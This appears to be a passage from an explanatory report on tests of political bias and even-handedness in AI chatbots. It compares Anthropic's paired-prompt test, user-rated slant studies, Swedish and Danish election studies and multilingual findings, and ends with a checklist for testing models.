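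The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic read the answers to find out why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. It also passed pairs in which both sides got help but one got the better argument. Claude failed both kinds of pair. The disagreement is partly about what even-handedness means, so a developer should decide whether a polite non-answer counts as help before choosing a grader.

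Results can depend heavily on the choice of grader. *Clash of Languages*, a later study by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), had three models from different developers grade the same pairs of answers. The strictest rated 85.9% of pairs even-handed and the most lenient 97.2%. That gap of about 11 points is far wider than the three points separating the top four models in Anthropic's table. However, the graders agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so model graders seem more reliable for finding a problem than for measuring its exact size.

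### Rising scores

Anthropic has kept using its test, and in April 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, it reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, the report on a new model's safety tests. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

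In October, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for even-handedness for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run news site couldn't find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score, so it ran a small test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts and a judge from another company. The two Claude models it tested were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

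A model can score this high and still be seriously biased on a few topics, because each topic accounts for only nine of the 1,350 pairs. A model that failed every task on abortion and immigration but passed all the others would still score 98.7%. Developers should therefore publish results by topic, and perhaps give more weight to the topics that matter most to voters, as Anthropic says an ideal test might.

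The prompts are also public, unlike Goldfarb and colleagues'. This lets outsiders repeat the test, but later models may have seen the prompts in training.

### Slant as users see it

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

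OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted to raters, about four times as slanted as Google's, which seemed the least. Raters couldn't tell the average Google or DeepSeek answer apart from a neutral one. xAI's models, which Elon Musk promotes as unbiased, came second for left-wing slant.

Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did, as the hostile media effect would predict. But Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, although that effect would have led them to see a right-wing one. Their agreement is the best evidence that the answers leaned left and that Republicans weren't just suspicious of AI.

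The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. People then found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model. But Hall warns that a factually correct answer may not look neutral, so ratings of slant work best for questions about values. The ratings are also expensive to repeat for every new model, and Hall says AI can't yet predict them accurately.

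### Two tests by news and research organisations

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions and checked whether the answers presented arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both perspectives 93% of the time. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the same pattern.

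In Anthropic's test, an earlier Gemini acknowledged opposing views in fewer than 31% of its answers. The model may have changed, but the prompts probably explain most of the difference. Users can expect to hear both sides when they ask whether the rich should pay more tax, but not when they ask for a speech in favour of it.

In May 2026, Forum AI tested four chatbots for accuracy as well as slant, asking them more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines three faults, it is a poor measure of neutrality on its own. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which a test of even-handedness would not detect. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left,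 while Grok's mostly leaned right.

### Writing about Swedish politics

American tests usually compare two parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before the September 2026 election in Sweden, where eight parties held seats in parliament. They took 97 policy proposals from popular online voting guides and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, and collected 148,302 responses.

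Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts from wholly in favour (+2) through balanced (0) to wholly against (−2). The average gives a model's position on each proposal. Asked about a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, so its position was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

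The other five models averaged +0.83. A user who asks only once might get a text that argues entirely for either side, even though the average of −0.46 looks like mild opposition.

GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal when given the neutral prompts, probably in part because of how those prompts were worded. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument in favour.

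A habit of agreeing can't explain Grok's answers about gender, though. It opposed adding a third legal gender and strongly supported repealing the law on changing one's legal gender (+1.92, compared with +0.79 for the others). The first proposal is progressive and the second conservative, so Grok took the conservative side on both. It also stood out on migration and crime.

All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. The measure may also have contributed to this result. The researchers coded each party's position on every issue as −2, −1, +1 or +2, then measured how far each model's position was from it. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every issue, which is 1 point from a mild position and 2 points from a strong one. It would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest positions,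 whichever side those positions were on.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) has a fair headline for GPT, but a model can also have a position near 0 because texts with strong opposing leanings cancel out. Two human coders had not yet finished checking the classifications. The study also left out users' earlier conversations, and the researchers next plan to study how these change the answers and whether the answers affect votes.

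University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and generally leaned to the centre or left. The Danish team used a candidate quiz and direct questions about voting, while the Swedish team asked for texts. A model might write balanced essays and still name a party when a user insists on a recommendation, so a developer should test both kinds of request.

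### The language of the prompt

Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether what a model presents as neutral depends on the user's language. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. They trained a program to tell the passages for and against apart, then used it to place the neutral ones on a line between them. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fell near the midpoint in English but close to its passages against immigration in another language, users of the two languages would be getting different versions of neutral from the same model.

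This happened on every topic. Language was linked to 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model to only 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The 11 models tended to shift in the same way, so switching to a competitor wouldn't help much. But all the models received the same translated phrases, and a different translation might have given somewhat different results.

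However, only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% arose within a single language, model and topic, mainly because the ten prompts were worded differently. A test with one prompt per topic therefore measures the wording as much as the model. The program's scores for individual passages were also rough, correlating with human ratings at only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. It did better on averages for whole topics.

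Amayuelas and colleagues also graded pairs of one-sided passages with a method like Anthropic's. Their chosen grader rated 85.5% of the pairs even-handed overall, but a high average can hide bias concentrated in a few topics. On gender, immigration and climate change, it rated only 60% to 75% of the pairs even-handed, and all 11 models favoured the same side.

### Why the tests disagree about Grok

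Grok has passed one test and failed others in opposite directions:

| Test | What the judges looked at | Result for Grok or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Whether opposite requests get equal help | 96% even-handed |
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | How slanted answers seem to Americans | Second most left-leaning company |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Direction of biased answers about the news | Mostly right |
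| Washington Post, June 2026 | Which side's arguments an answer presents | Left more often than not |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, summer 2026 | Position of texts on Swedish proposals | More conservative than five other models on migration, crime and gender |

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model can write equally good speeches for both sides and still take a side on an open question. It can also lean left on some issues and right on others, so the choice of questions affects the result. In Sweden, "more conservative" meant more conservative than the other models, most of which may lean left by American standards. The tests also covered different versions of Grok, whose political leanings have changed over time.

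Questionnaires add another source of disagreement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* shows that a model's position on the Political Compass shifts with the instructions, the language and the answer format. The researchers averaged results over different orders and labels for the answer options. This procedure places a model that picks answers at random exactly in the centre, so a small model that doesn't understand the questions can appear moderate.

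A claim that a model is neutral means little unless it specifies the kind of neutrality, the task, the judge, the language and the model version. If the aim is equal help, paired requests are the right main test. A developer aiming for objectivity also needs open questions and fact-checks. None of these tests is enough for depolarisation.

### A checklist for testing a model

- **Charged prompts.** Write angry questions from each side, and have people from both sides confirm that they are about equally provocative. Compare each answer with the answer to a calm version of the same question.
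- **Long conversations.** Anthropic's test scores one reply to one short prompt. Simulate users who lean left or right, let them argue for ten or twenty turns, and check whether the model drifts towards them. Repeat some conversations with a saved history that reveals the user's politics.
- **Human raters from each side.** Have people who disagree about an issue rate a sample of answers, as in the PARETO study, and compare their ratings with the AI grader's. If the grader agrees with one side much more than with the other, its scores will carry that side's view of fairness.
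- **Other countries.** Have local experts write the prompts, because a translated question about gun rights may mean little in Sweden. Use several wordings in each language, and compare the model with all the main parties.
- **Refusals.** Count refusals separately for matched requests from each side. Include replies that avoid the question by calling it complex, since a lenient grader may pass them.
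- **Effects on people.** All the tests above score text or ask people how it looks. None shows whether readers changed their opinions, felt less hostile or formed a more accurate picture of their opponents. To find out, run a randomised experiment like the one for comparing value framings, including the follow-up a month later.
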